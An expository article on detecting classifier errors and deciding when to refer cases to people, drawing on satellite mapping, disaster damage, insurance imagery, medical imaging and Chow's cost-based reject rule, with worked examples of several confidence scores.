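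In general, if p is the share of the forest cleared, d the share of the clearing that the classifier detects and f the share of intact forest that it wrongly flags, then:

false share of mapped clearing = f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + dp)

To bring the false share down to 10% in this forest, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one intact hectare in 900.

The false patches also distort trends. If loggers cleared only 500 hectares the next year, 98,500 hectares of forest would still be standing, and the same classifier would map the 500 correctly and another 985 falsely. Clearing would have halved, but the mapped total of 1,485 hectares would be only a quarter lower than the year before. Statisticians can correct the total by checking a random sample of places, but that doesn't tell a forest ranger which patches are false. A ranger who visited every patch on the first year's map would still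 find forest standing on half of the mapped area.

False flags are much easier to find than missed clearing, because they all lie within the 2% of the forest that the map marks as cleared. If the classifier overlooked 100 of the 1,000 cleared hectares, they would lie somewhere among the more than 98,000 hectares it labeled as intact.

### Flood maps

In *Land cover and flood type govern the detection limits*, Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tested a flood classifier on 19 floods from six continents, none of which were in its training data. The classifier is a version of Prithvi-EO-2.0, a *foundation model* that NASA and IBM trained on a very large collection of images so that others could adapt it to particular tasks. The researchers compared the classifier's maps with two existing products. One uses radar and shows only temporary floodwater. The other uses optical images and shows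 all surface water, including permanent lakes and rivers.

They measured agreement in two ways. *Intersection over union* (IoU) is the area that both maps mark as water, divided by the area that at least one of them marks. The *F1 score* is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two maps' water areas. If two maps each show 100 square kilometres of water and overlap on 60 of them, the IoU is 60/140, or 43%, and the F1 score is 120/200, or 0.60.

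| Land cover | IoU with the radar map | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Cropland | 52% | 0.69 |
| Wetland | 45% | 0.62 |
| Grassland | 41% | 0.58 |
| Built-up areas | 4% | 0.09 |
| Tree cover | 4% | 0.09 |

An optical camera cannot detect water under a forest canopy. Each pixel covers 30 by 30 metres, so in towns, streets, roofs, shadows and water blend together. The average F1 score was also higher for river floods (0.69) than for flash floods (0.55) or tropical cyclones (0.56).

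Missing a flood in a built-up area is serious for a rescue service because the people who need rescuing are often in towns. A coordinator who assumed that an unmarked suburb was dry could send the boats elsewhere. Kolluru and colleagues advise against relying on the model alone for flash floods, cyclones or any area that consists mainly of trees or buildings, but they consider it dependable for river floods over open land. Even there, the images usually become available two or three days after the satellite takes them, so the maps are probably more useful for planning relief than for the first rescues.

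False flooding could also mislead relief planners. On average, only 49% of the water that the model mapped also appeared in the radar map, although the two maps agreed on about 90% of all pixels. Some of the excess was on waterlogged fields that the radar map did not mark as flooded. Aid allocated by mapped area could therefore go to farms that had never been under water. Shadows added more false flooding in hilly areas. In Italy, filters for shadows and other false signals removed 19% of the mapped flood, compared with an average of 3% over all the events.

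These figures measure agreement between maps, and the researchers had no independent ground truth. Compared with the map of all surface water, the model appeared to miss water more often than it marked water where the map showed none. The map confirmed 75% of the water the model marked, but the model missed 40% of the water on the map. Much of the difference comes from the two products' different definitions of water. Radar-based models also perform poorly in towns and under trees, so errors in the radar map may explain some of the disagreement there.

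Many of the errors did not come from the classifier. The team found 23 ways the mapping process could fail, and only six of them arose while the model was processing images. The others included faults in correcting for terrain shadows and in aligning the finished map with the reference maps. On the first attempt to map a flood in Brazil, only 4.9% of the mapped water matched the optical reference map, and the model found only 4.6% of the water in the reference map. After the team corrected the alignment, dates and definitions, these figures rose to 82% and 72%. A failure detector that uses only the classifier's confidence could not have caught a misaligned map, because the classifier may have labeled every pixel correctly before the software put the pixels in the wrong place.

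A check on the finished map might work better. The researchers counted the separate patches of water per square kilometre of mapped flood. Maps with fewer than five always had an F1 score above 0.7, and maps with more than 15 never exceeded 0.5. A relief agency could use this number to decide which maps a person should check, although the team derived the cut-offs from the same 19 floods and did not test them on new ones.

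### Building damage after disasters

*An Advanced Dirichlet Prior Network for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Remote Sensing* (Gawlikowski, Saha and colleagues, 2022) points out that an unreliable map could send rescuers to the wrong site after an earthquake, and people could die as a result. That example is hypothetical, but misread images have already caused harm. When Hurricane Laura struck Lake Charles, Louisiana, officials used drone images in place of inspections on the ground. People mislabeled the images, and the mistakes led to the demolition of houses that could have been repaired. The agencies involved then rejected virtual inspections for future disasters.

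In *Now you see it, Now you don't*, Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) cite this case from a US National Academies study and ask how far the labels used to train damage classifiers can be trusted. They compared the labels for 15,814 buildings that both satellites and drones had photographed after three hurricanes. People had labeled the buildings in each type of image without seeing the other, using the same scale from "no damage" to "destroyed". The labels differed for at least 29% of the buildings. Labels from two satellite images of the same building differed only 7.4% of the time, so most of the disagreement came from the difference between satellites and drones.

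Damage usually looked milder in satellite images than in drone images. When a building's drone label was "major damage", its satellite label was "no damage" or "minor damage" more than twice as often as it was "major damage". Both sources gave about the same number of destroyed buildings. A classifier that reproduced the satellite labels perfectly might therefore count collapsed houses fairly well but miss many that were unsafe to live in. The drone labels may also be wrong, because nobody compared them with inspections on the ground, and flooding inside a house may be invisible from above.

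The labels are also uncertain within each type of image. In *Looks Can be Deceiving*, Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2026) examined 74,128 damage labels from 187 people, most of them high-school students. A committee eventually changed 37% of the first labels for satellite images. Even after one reviewer had checked the labels, the committee changed 21% of those for satellite images and 7% of those for drone images.

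Wrong labels also make failure detectors hard to judge. If a classifier reproduces a wrong label, its answer counts as correct in testing. A detector that flags the answer then appears to raise a false alarm, even though it found a real error.

Classifiers miss some damage because the images lack detail. *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response* (2025) tested Europe's Sentinel satellites, whose images show much less detail than those from commercial satellites. Classifiers did well on wildfires, floods and tsunamis, which alter large continuous areas, but found none of the damage in a test on an earthquake in Mexico. A result from one earthquake can't show how often classifiers would miss all the damage.

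A map can show where its makers could not see. After earthquakes struck the Venezuelan coast in June 2026, *HASTE* mapped about 72,000 buildings. Clouds hid 3,000 of them, and *HASTE* marked these as unknown so that they would not look undamaged. It flagged 8,400 others as damaged, or 12% of the visible buildings. Where two satellite images gave different results for a building, it recorded the disagreement for someone to review. The method ignores rubble that has fallen outside a building's original outline, so it can still miss damaged buildings that no cloud hides.

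### Roofs and home insurance

An error about a single property can cost its owner a lot of money, whether it occurs in a satellite check of European farm payments or in an American insurer's aerial photograph of a roof. Insurers use such photographs to decide, without sending an inspector, whether to renew a policy. The Maine Bureau of Insurance's *Use of Aerial Imagery by Homeowners Insurers* (2025) lists complaints about images that were more than 18 months old, showed no clear damage or showed the wrong building. Some homeowners learned only shortly before a hearing that their insurer had relied on an aerial image.

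In *ARS Urges Homeowners to Document Issues Amid Insurance Nonrenewal*, the chief executive of ARS Roofing & Gutters, a roofing company with an interest in the matter, describes a customer who had replaced a roof about a year earlier. The insurer demanded another new roof because an aerial image appeared to show moss. An inspection found only water stains, and the insurer renewed the policy after receiving photographs. For its report on disputes over roofs, The Standard, a San Francisco news outlet, interviewed more than 25 homeowners who had received nonrenewal notices.

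These accounts don't show how often software, rather than a person, misread the image. No one can calculate an error rate from the complaints either, because a homeowner who loses insurance when a healthy roof is misjudged has reason to object, but no one complains when an insurer overlooks a rotten one.

State regulators have responded with similar rules. In March 2024, Connecticut told insurers that they could not refuse renewal solely because of cosmetic damage in an aerial image (PropertyCasualty360, 2024). Two months later, Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner complained that some images "barely identify the structure of the home" (Insurance Journal, 2024). Kentucky requires images to have a date stamp from the last twelve months and does not accept streaks or discolouration as sufficient evidence of a worn-out roof (PropertyCasualty360, 2026).

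The Maryland Insurance Administration's *Cancellations, Nonrenewals, and Claim Denials Based on Satellite and Aerial Imagery* (2025) describes an approach similar to the answer-or-refer rule. If an image suggests a problem but doesn't clearly establish it, the insurer should investigate further by obtaining a better image or inspecting the property. An insurer that denies a claim based on a blurry image commits an unfair practice under state law. If the homeowner contests a cancellation at a hearing, the insurer must show that the cancellation was justified.

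Such rules work only if homeowners know about the image. Tennessee's regulator wants insurers to give homeowners copies of the images and let them dispute what the images appear to show (Tennessee Department of Commerce and Insurance's *TDCI Shares Important Considerations for the Use of Aerial Imagery*). A California bill, AB 1559, would require similar steps and, before owners lost coverage, give them a chance to prove that they had fixed the problem, according to the law blog Property Insurance Coverage Law.

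### Images discarded in orbit

Some errors destroy the evidence needed to correct them. Satellites record more images than they can transmit during their brief contacts with ground stations, and many of those images show mostly cloud. Engineers have therefore put classifiers on board to discard cloudy images. If a classifier discards a clear image by mistake, nobody on the ground can recover it.

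The European Space Agency tried filtering out cloudy images on board PhiSat-1, a small satellite launched in September 2020. Its classifier had to separate images with at least 70% cloud from the rest. *CloudScout* (Giuffrida, Diana and colleagues, 2020) reports that the classifier had to be right at least 85% of the time, and that false positives (usable images labeled as cloudy) could make up no more than 1.2% of its results. These limits allowed many more cloudy images to be sent than clear ones to be lost, which makes sense because sending a cloudy image wastes only some capacity.

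The classifier met both limits in tests on images adapted from another satellite. It was right 92% of the time. False positives, which are usable images marked as cloudy, made up 1.03% of all results, or a little under 2% of the usable images. The classifier would have let through about one in six of the cloudy images.

*CloudScout* reports that its classifier mistook ice for a continuation of the cloud in an image of the Aral Sea. Clouds covered 35% of the image, so the satellite should have kept it, but the classifier gave it a 99% probability of being cloudy. A confidence threshold would not have saved the image. If the same mistake happened every winter, scientists would have a gap in their record of the ice and might not know why.

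Engineers can measure how many clear images a classifier wrongly discards only while the satellite keeps every image. During its first checks in orbit, PhiSat-1 saved every image with the classifier's decision so that the team on the ground could compare them (SatNews, 2020). Once a satellite starts deleting images, its operators can still count the discarded images but can't tell how many were clear.

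The losses can be much larger than PhiSat-1's limits suggest. Furutanpey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clear-Weighted Bit Allocation for Satellite Downlinks*, applied two published discard rules to images that experts had labeled. Discarding images with more than 70% cloud deleted 21% of the clear pixels, and a 50% limit deleted 29%. Most of the loss came from images that the cloud detector had wrongly put over the limit. The rest was clear ground in images that really were over the limit, which even a perfect detector would have deleted. The researchers used their own detector, and on images closer to its training data the losses were only 5% and 10%. The larger figures therefore show how much clear ground a discard rule can delete after a distribution shift, but they don't measure PhiSat-1's losses.

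A satellite that passes over the same place repeatedly can catch some of these errors. *Revisiting-Aware In-Orbit Edge Computing for Earth Observation* (2026) proposes storing the most recent cloud labels for each place. If all the labels for a place are "cloudy", the satellite compares images from different passes, because clouds will have moved while snow and ice will look much the same.

Furutanpey and colleagues prefer to keep every image, using software that compresses cloudy areas heavily and uses most of the data for clear ones. If the software mistakes a clear area for cloud, the image loses some detail there but still reaches the ground. On one small computer of the kind that might fly on a satellite, compressing an image took 19.6 milliseconds, while the cloud detector alone took 36.9.

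### The false alarm of 1983

People sometimes have to judge a satellite warning before they can check it. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched one nuclear missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, but he later said that his decision had been at best a 50-50 guess. No missiles arrived, and investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov faced the same problem as anyone who receives a confident wrong answer, although the Soviet system was nothing like a modern neural network.

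## When is it better for a classifier to hand a case over than to answer?

Unlike Petrov with the Soviet warning, hospitals and mapping agencies usually have time for a second opinion. But getting one takes money and staff time, and doing so for every image would remove most of the reason for using a classifier. Whether to refer an image therefore depends on how likely the classifier is to be wrong, how serious an error would be, and how much money and time the referral would take. C. K. Chow, who worked on machines for reading printed characters, combined these three quantities in a simple rule more than fifty years ago.

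### The argument for a failure detector

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, give the usual reason for wanting a failure detector. A machine-learning model always returns an answer, even when the answer is likely to be wrong, and in some uses a mistake has severe consequences. The argument rests on four premises:

1. Developers cannot eliminate a classifier's errors.
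2. Some of the errors are costly.
3. A better judge is available at a price.
4. A detector can tell wrong answers from right ones before anyone knows the true class.

Errors persist for at least two reasons, according to *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025). Some images are ambiguous. If 20 of every 100 patients whose lesions look the same have cancer, a classifier that calls all these lesions benign will be wrong about 20 of them, and no network could separate them using the image alone. Other errors come from the network's limits, and a stronger network would avoid them. If a classifier made no errors, every alarm from a detector would be false.

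Even frequent errors may not justify a detector if they do little harm. When a classifier confuses two harmless kinds of skin lesion, correcting the error may not be worth a dermatologist's time.

If the reviewer is no better than the classifier, referral adds expense and delay without removing errors. Whether a reviewer can do better depends on why the case was referred. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes *ambiguity rejection*, for images whose class is unclear, from *novelty rejection*, for images unlike those in the training set. A dermatologist may recognize a type of lesion that was missing from the training set. But looking longer at an ambiguous photograph may not help, and the patient may need a biopsy. An analyst can't find floodwater under a forest canopy by studying the same optical image, and may need satellite radar images instead.

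Finally, a detector that can't tell errors from correct answers is no better than referral at random, which leaves the selective risk unchanged.

### Chow's rule

Chow (1957) assigned separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. Highleyman (1962) discusses a simpler case in which every error has the same cost, a rejection costs less and a correct answer costs nothing. Let p be the probability that the classifier's answer to an image is wrong, L the cost of an error and c the cost of a referral. If the classifier answers, the expected cost is p × L. If it refers the image, the cost is c, whether or not its answer would have been right. Referral is cheaper when pL is greater than c, so:

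**refer if p > c / L**

This is Chow's rule, which he set out in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

Suppose that missing a cancer is 100 times as bad as having to do a second reading. A hospital should then refer any scan on which the classifier's chance of missing a cancer is above a threshold of 1%. The classifier gave the ultrasound scan described earlier a 94% probability of "benign tumour", but it also gave "malignant tumour" a probability of 4.7%. If those probabilities are accurate, accepting the answer is on average at least 4.7 times as bad as doing a second reading, so a radiologist should look at the scan.

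Now suppose an agency makes a cheap land-cover map, and a wrong label on a tile costs the map's users only twice as much as an analyst's check. The threshold rises to 50%, so a tile that the classifier labels "pasture" with 55% confidence goes onto the map unchecked. If a check costs at least as much as an error, the agency should never refer a tile.

The rule so far assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer has a probability r of getting the image wrong, the expected loss from referral is c + rL, and the condition becomes p − r > c/L. In the cancer example, referral is then better only if the classifier's chance of error exceeds the reviewer's by more than one percentage point. Here r is the reviewer's chance of error on that image, not their average error rate. The same cases are often hard for both people and software, as in the lung pathology trial, so using the average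 rate can make referral look more useful than it is.

The same arithmetic shows when a whole system is worth having. The detector in the first section's example referred 1,000 of 10,000 images and caught 300 of the 500 errors. The table gives total costs, measured in referrals, assuming reviewers make no mistakes.

| Cost of one error | Answer everything | Use the detector | Refer everything |
|---|---|---|---|
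| 2 referrals | 1,000 | 1,400 | 10,000 |
| 20 referrals | 10,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 referrals | 50,000 | 21,000 | 10,000 |

At this threshold, the detector is the best choice only when one error is as bad as about 3 to 45 referrals. If an error is as bad as 100 referrals, the hospital would do better to have people read every scan, or to refer many more of them. If the detector chose its 1,000 images at random, it would at best tie with the other two options, when an error is as bad as 20 referrals. Otherwise, one of them would be better.

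A classifier may have to refer most images to reach a low error rate. *MedJev* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about medical images. It was right on 62% of 36,286 test cases. On the 14.4% of cases where it was most confident, it was right 93% of the time, but a clinician would have to handle the other 85.6%. If an error were 100 times as bad as a referral, the error rate of about 7% in the confident group would make answering those cases about seven times as bad as referring them.

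### When one kind of error costs more

A missed cancer and a false alarm rarely cost the same. Let q be the probability that a patient has cancer, M the cost of a missed cancer and F the cost of a false alarm. The answer "no cancer" has an expected cost of qM, and "cancer" has an expected cost of (1 − q)F. Referral is best only if it is cheaper than both answers:

**refer if c / M < q < 1 − c / F**

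Each answer now has its own threshold. The table measures costs in second readings.

| Missed cancer (M) | False alarm (F) | Answer "no cancer" | Refer | Answer "cancer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | q below 1% | 1% to 99% | q above 99% |
| 100 | 5 | q below 1% | 1% to 80% | q above 80% |
| 20 | 5 | q below 5% | 5% to 80% | q above 80% |
| 100 | 1 | q below about 1% | never | q above about 1% |

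When false alarms are less harmful, the confidence needed to answer "cancer" falls from 99% to 80%, but "no cancer" still needs 99%. A detector with one threshold for both answers would either accept too many "no cancer" answers or refer too many "cancer" answers. In the last row, a false alarm is no worse than a second reading, perhaps because it leads only to a second reading. Answering "cancer" then has the same effect as a referral, so a separate referral option adds nothing.

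*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives the general rule for any number of classes. A table lists the loss from giving each answer when each class is true. The classifier chooses the answer with the lowest expected loss, but refers the image instead if that loss exceeds the loss from referral.

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates also account for some mistakes being more harmful than others, but without handing cases to a person. When their add-on predicts that the classifier has made a dangerous kind of mistake, it changes the answer to one in a safer group of classes, such as from benign to malignant. This makes sense if false alarms do little harm or no reviewer is available, but the add-on can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

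### Costs and probabilities in practice

The rule is hard to apply exactly because, as *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out, users usually don't know the costs, and nobody has the exact probabilities. The costs may also be in different units. For example, a hospital might measure a missed cancer in years of life and a second reading in minutes.

A hospital can limit the selective risk or the share of images it refers, instead of deciding how many referrals are as bad as one error. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* proves that the best policy is still to refer the images with the highest expected loss. But any such limit implies a judgment about how bad an error is compared with a referral. If a department has room to refer 20% of its scans, and the least doubtful of these has a 4% chance of error, it is acting as though one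 error were as bad as 25 referrals.

A purely statistical criterion also implies how harmful an error is relative to a referral. In *DOCTOR*, Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021) derive the rule that minimizes the sum of the share of correct answers referred and the share of errors accepted. It refers every image whose error probability is above the classifier's overall error rate. If the classifier is wrong 5% of the time, the threshold is 5%, which would be right if an error did as much harm as 20 referrals. That threshold would be far too lenient when an error means a missed cancer, and far too strict for a low-stakes map.

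Calibration matters more here than it does for ranking. In the simulation by Bernhardt and colleagues, when the overconfident model's stated confidence was 99%, the true chance of a correct answer was only 90%. A hospital that applied the 1% rule to those figures would accept answers with a 10% chance of being wrong. This danger is realistic, since *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites work arguing that medical image classifiers remain overconfident even after developers have tried to calibrate them.

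Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities are wrong. They proposed a separate threshold for each class and reported better results on remote-sensing images from several sensors. Separate thresholds can help if, for example, a classifier is overconfident about pasture but not about rivers.

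The rule doesn't need every probability to be exact. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which a referral is a fifth as bad as an error. The classifier should then answer whenever its chance of being right is above 80%, whether that chance is 88% or 96%. Developers therefore need accurate probabilities mainly around the threshold. That is harder when the error is a missed cancer than when it is a mistake on a low-stakes map, because for the cancer they have to tell a 0.5% chance of error from a 2% chance.

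### Three objections

Developers might do more good by improving the classifier than by adding a detector. A more accurate classifier needs fewer referrals, and Rabanser and Papernot's analysis suggests that better training can also improve the ranking. If a network estimates the class probabilities more accurately, its largest softmax probability will usually be a better guide to its errors.

A detector that hands cases over can reduce errors to a rate that would be hard to reach by improving the classifier alone. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes, and it got 7.1% of the test images wrong. Using a simple confidence score to hand over about 15% of the images left only 2.05% of the remaining answers wrong. To reach that rate on all the images, a developer would have to eliminate about 70% of the errors, which is impossible if too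 many of the images are ambiguous.

Granese and colleagues note that a well-trained classifier may make too few errors for a developer to train a separate detector on them. This favours scores that come directly from the classifier's output.

A detector adds little when a person reads every image carefully before seeing the software's answer, because the hospital already has a second opinion. Some clinicians object to detectors because a person checks every image anyway, but rule-out software and most satellite maps have no such reader, and where there is one, automation bias can weaken the check. The choice is then between giving every image the same brief look and spending more time on the doubtful ones.

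The most serious objection is that a detector is least likely to catch the confident errors, which are the worst ones. *Confident but Unreliable* (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, on brain MRI scans. Depending on the model, 33% to 46% of all answers were wrong despite a stated confidence of at least 80%. The most accurate model overall, Gemma-4-12B, was also the most confident when it was wrong. Adapting a smaller general model for medicine did not improve it in this respect.

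These models stated their own confidence, which may be a poorer guide than a score computed from a classifier's output. A strict threshold would also catch some of the errors. If a missed cancer is as bad as 100 unnecessary second readings, the hospital would refer a case when the model answers "no cancer" with 80% or even 98% confidence. But no practical threshold on the same score will catch an error made with 99.9% confidence.

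A different score may catch such an error. Shin and Kim combined the largest softmax probability with a measure of how typical an image's features are of the network's chosen class. Of the three networks they report in detail, the one whose softmax score was worst at detecting failures improved the most, but its average AUROC for detecting failures on shifted photographs rose only from 0.832 to 0.841. They acknowledge that their detector cannot find an error if the image looks typical of the wrong class.

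The objection therefore holds for some errors, but a detector can still be useful. The detector in the cost table missed 200 of 500 errors, yet it halved the total cost when one error counted as much as 20 referrals. A hospital still has to count the errors the detector misses, and it can't assume that an accepted answer is safe.

### What researchers promise and what they test

Jaeger and colleagues criticize researchers for justifying detectors with one problem and testing them on another. They write that many papers begin with some version of the claim that classifiers can fail silently on data unlike their training data, so detecting their errors is essential in tasks such as medical diagnosis or autonomous driving. Four research fields share this aim, but each uses its own tests, so methods meant for the same job are rarely compared with each other.

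The tests also leave out most causes of failure. Three of the fields almost always use test images of the same kind as the training images. The fourth, out-of-distribution detection, uses only images from new classes. Tests in all four fields seldom include changes that affect the picture but not its true class, such as a new scanner or blur. Out-of-distribution studies measure whether a detector finds unfamiliar images, even though the stated purpose of most that involve a classifier is to find the classifier's errors.

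Papers about dangerous errors often test on everyday photographs or videos, which is another mismatch. The table compares the introductions of four detector papers with their main tests. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet is a much larger collection with 1,000 classes.

| Paper | Uses named in the introduction | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
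| Yan and Weng (2025), in *RAT* | Autonomous driving | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet |
| Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* | Face identification, anomaly detection | ImageNet and shifted versions of it |
| Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* | Autonomous driving, medical diagnosis | Four collections of videos of actions |
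| Shin and Kim | Deployed vision models in general | ImageNet, shifted photographs and CIFAR-100 |

Yan and Weng also mention healthcare in their abstract. None of the four papers reports a main test on medical scans, satellite images or road scenes, though two test several kinds of distribution shift. Shin and Kim leave medical imaging to future work. Gogulapati acknowledges that the experiments on *ShiftGuard* include no distribution shift, despite its name.

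Everyday photographs are a reasonable place to start testing error detectors, because they are public and plentiful, and researchers can compare many methods on the same images. These tests mainly measure whether a detector can tell errors from correct answers, and even those results may not carry over to medical scans or satellite images, since Jaeger and colleagues found that results varied between image collections. They don't measure how much harm an error does or how skilled a reviewer is. Calling a cat a dog counts the same as calling a truck a ship, whereas a hospital needs to know how many of the accepted errors are missed cancers.

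Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates also cite medical diagnosis and driving, but they did test their add-on with medical images of skin lesions and prostate tissue. They counted dangerous confusions separately from other errors.

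## How does a detector pick out the answers likely to be wrong?

All failure detectors use the answer-or-refer rule, but they compute the confidence score in different ways. Nobody knows the true class when the score is needed, so a detector has to use something that tends to differ between right and wrong answers. It may use the spread of the class probabilities, disagreement between networks, the image's resemblance to the training images, or the effect of small changes to the image, but some errors show none of these signs.

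### Scores from the classifier's own output

The simplest confidence score is the largest softmax probability:

g(x) = max(p₁, …, pₙ)

A classifier's confidence falls when an image has features of more than one class, because the logits of those classes are then close together. But it stays high when the features point strongly to the wrong class. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested whether vision-language models could recognize a pneumothorax (collapsed lung). One of them, MedGemma, had an average confidence of 99.2% but was right only 66.3% of the time.

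Three other models in that test answered "no" for all 432 images that showed a pneumothorax. Their outputs still contained information that separated these images from those without one. If a model always answers "no", separating the two groups is the same as separating its errors from its correct answers. A detector might therefore catch some of the errors even though the answers are useless.

DOCTOR, the method of Granese and colleagues, uses all the class probabilities instead of only the largest:

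D(x) = (1 − Σpₖ²) / Σpₖ²

The term 1 − Σpₖ² is the chance that two classes drawn at random according to the probabilities would differ. D is zero when one class has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. A high D is a sign of error, so the detector refers images whose D is above a threshold. The table compares two outputs from a three-class classifier. Its last column gives the *margin*, the gap between the two largest logits, another common confidence score.

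| Class probabilities | Largest probability | DOCTOR | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.46 / 0.54 = 0.85 | 1.25 |
| 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.465 / 0.535 = 0.87 | 1.54 |

The two outputs have the same largest probability. DOCTOR scores the second as slightly more doubtful, while the margin scores the first as more doubtful because its second-largest probability is higher. If the probabilities are accurate, both answers have a 30% chance of being wrong, so it is correct to rank them equally. DOCTOR and the margin can do better than the largest probability only if the probabilities are inaccurate in a way that shows in those of the other classes. With two classes, all three scores rank the images identically, as long as the classifier always chooses the more probable class.

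Granese and colleagues prove lower and upper limits on the true chance of error, but these limits also depend on how accurate the probabilities are. For the first output, the limits are 0.27 and 0.46 if the probabilities are exact. If the true probabilities were instead 0.63, 0.24 and 0.13, the lower limit would fall to zero and the upper limit would rise to 0.76.

Developers often correct overconfidence by *temperature scaling*, which divides every logit by the same number before softmax. Rabanser and Papernot point out that when there are more than two classes, this can slightly change how images rank by largest probability. For example, dividing the logits by 2 breaks the tie in the table, giving largest probabilities of 0.523 and 0.519. Such changes are usually too small to make much difference to failure detection, and Bernhardt and colleagues write that temperature scaling doesn't affect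 it.

### Several networks, or several runs of one

A network's training starts from random numbers, so training again on the same images produces a somewhat different network. An *ensemble* averages the class probabilities of several such networks and usually takes the largest average as its confidence score. If one network makes an error because of randomness in its training, the others may give different answers, which lowers this score.

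The average can hide why an image is doubtful. Suppose three networks all give an ultrasound scan a 70% probability of showing a benign tumour. For another scan, they give 90%, 90% and 30%. The average is 70% in both cases, but the networks agree about the first scan and disagree about the second. *Mutual information* measures this disagreement:

I(x) = H(average of the outputs) − average of H(each output), where H(p) = −Σpₖ ln pₖ

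H is the *entropy*, which is larger when the probability is more spread out. I is 0 for the first scan and 0.19 for the second. The first scan may be ambiguous, whereas more training images might settle the disagreement about the second.

*CUPID* (2026) describes an add-on that uses a single network to estimate the two kinds of uncertainty separately. The estimate of ambiguity was better at finding errors in a glaucoma task, while the estimate of gaps in what the network has learned was better for skin lesions. A developer can't assume that the best measure for one disease will be the best for another.

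*Monte Carlo dropout* imitates an ensemble with one network. Many developers train networks with dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's internal units at each step, and they normally stop using it after training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on, runs the same image through the network several times and averages the outputs. Bernhardt and colleagues switched units off with a probability of 10% and used ten runs, and found no notable benefit from more runs. The variants come from a single training run, so they probably share more mistakes than separately trained networks do.

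Neither method can detect an error that all the networks or variants make with high confidence. This could realistically happen, because they all learn from the same images and labels.

### Distance to the training images

A detector can also check whether an image resembles training images of the class that the classifier chose. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, propose a ratio called the trust score, or TrustScore:

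TrustScore = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

The method first discards the most isolated training images of each class, since these may be mislabeled or unusual. It then finds the remaining image in each class that is nearest to the image being classified. It usually measures distance between the features that the network computes, because two photographs of the same kind of lesion can differ in almost every pixel.

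Suppose a classifier labels a skin lesion benign, and the lesion's features lie 2 units from the nearest benign training image and 6 from the nearest malignant one. The TrustScore is 6/2, or 3, which supports the answer. If the classifier had labeled the lesion malignant, the score would be 2/6, or 1/3. A low score can reveal an error that the softmax probability does not, if the final layer assigns the wrong class to features that resemble those of the true class.

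The score can fail when an image is unlike the training data or when classes overlap. An image 20 units from the benign class and 60 from the malignant class also scores 3, although it resembles neither, so a kind of lesion missing from the training set could receive a high score. Bernhardt and colleagues found that the score did poorly on kidney cells and on pneumonia, two tasks in which the network's features did not separate the classes well. Jiang and colleagues prove that a low score probably means the classifier disagrees with the best possible classifier, but this doesn't help when the best possible classifier would also be wrong.

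Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) object in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* that searching a large training set is slow and that distances become less meaningful when each image has hundreds of features. Adding a distance measure to other scores can even make error detection worse, as Gogulapati found when combining it with softmax confidence and entropy.

### A second model trained to predict errors

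Corbière and colleagues propose *ConfidNet*, a second network that predicts how much probability the classifier gave to the true class. When the classifier is wrong, it may still give its chosen class a high probability, but it usually gives the true class a low one. If it gives three classes probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 and the second class is the true one, ConfidNet's ideal score is 0.20 instead of 0.70.

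A classifier with K classes must be right if it assigns the true class a probability above 1/2, and wrong if that probability is below 1/K. Between these limits, it could be either. With three classes, for example, a classifier that assigns the true class a probability of 0.40 is right if the other two have 0.35 and 0.25, but wrong if they have 0.45 and 0.15.

The true class is known only for labeled images, so ConfidNet has to learn to estimate its probability. The developer first trains the classifier and fixes its numbers, then adds five layers that turn its features into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts these layers to minimize the squared difference between the score and the true class's probability:

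loss = average of (ConfidNet's score − probability of the true class)²

Finally, the developer copies the part of the classifier that computes the features and adjusts the copy as well. ConfidNet can then learn features that the classifier doesn't use, while the classifier's answers stay the same.

A simpler target would be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) suggests that the true class's probability works better, especially when there are few errors to learn from, because it contains more information. This probability distinguishes an error in which the true class had a probability of 45% from one in which it had 2%.

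The guarantees at 1/2 and 1/K apply only to the actual probability of the true class, but ConfidNet estimates that probability and can be wrong. Qiu and Miikkulainen (2020), in *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model*, point out that ConfidNet is an ordinary network, so an unfamiliar image could receive an arbitrary score without warning.

*RED* corrects the softmax score with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a new case's value from those of similar known cases. If a classifier's largest probability is 0.94, but it was right on only 74% of similar training cases with that probability, RED would subtract about 0.20, giving a score of about 0.74. It also estimates the uncertainty of this score, which is greater when few training cases resemble the new one.

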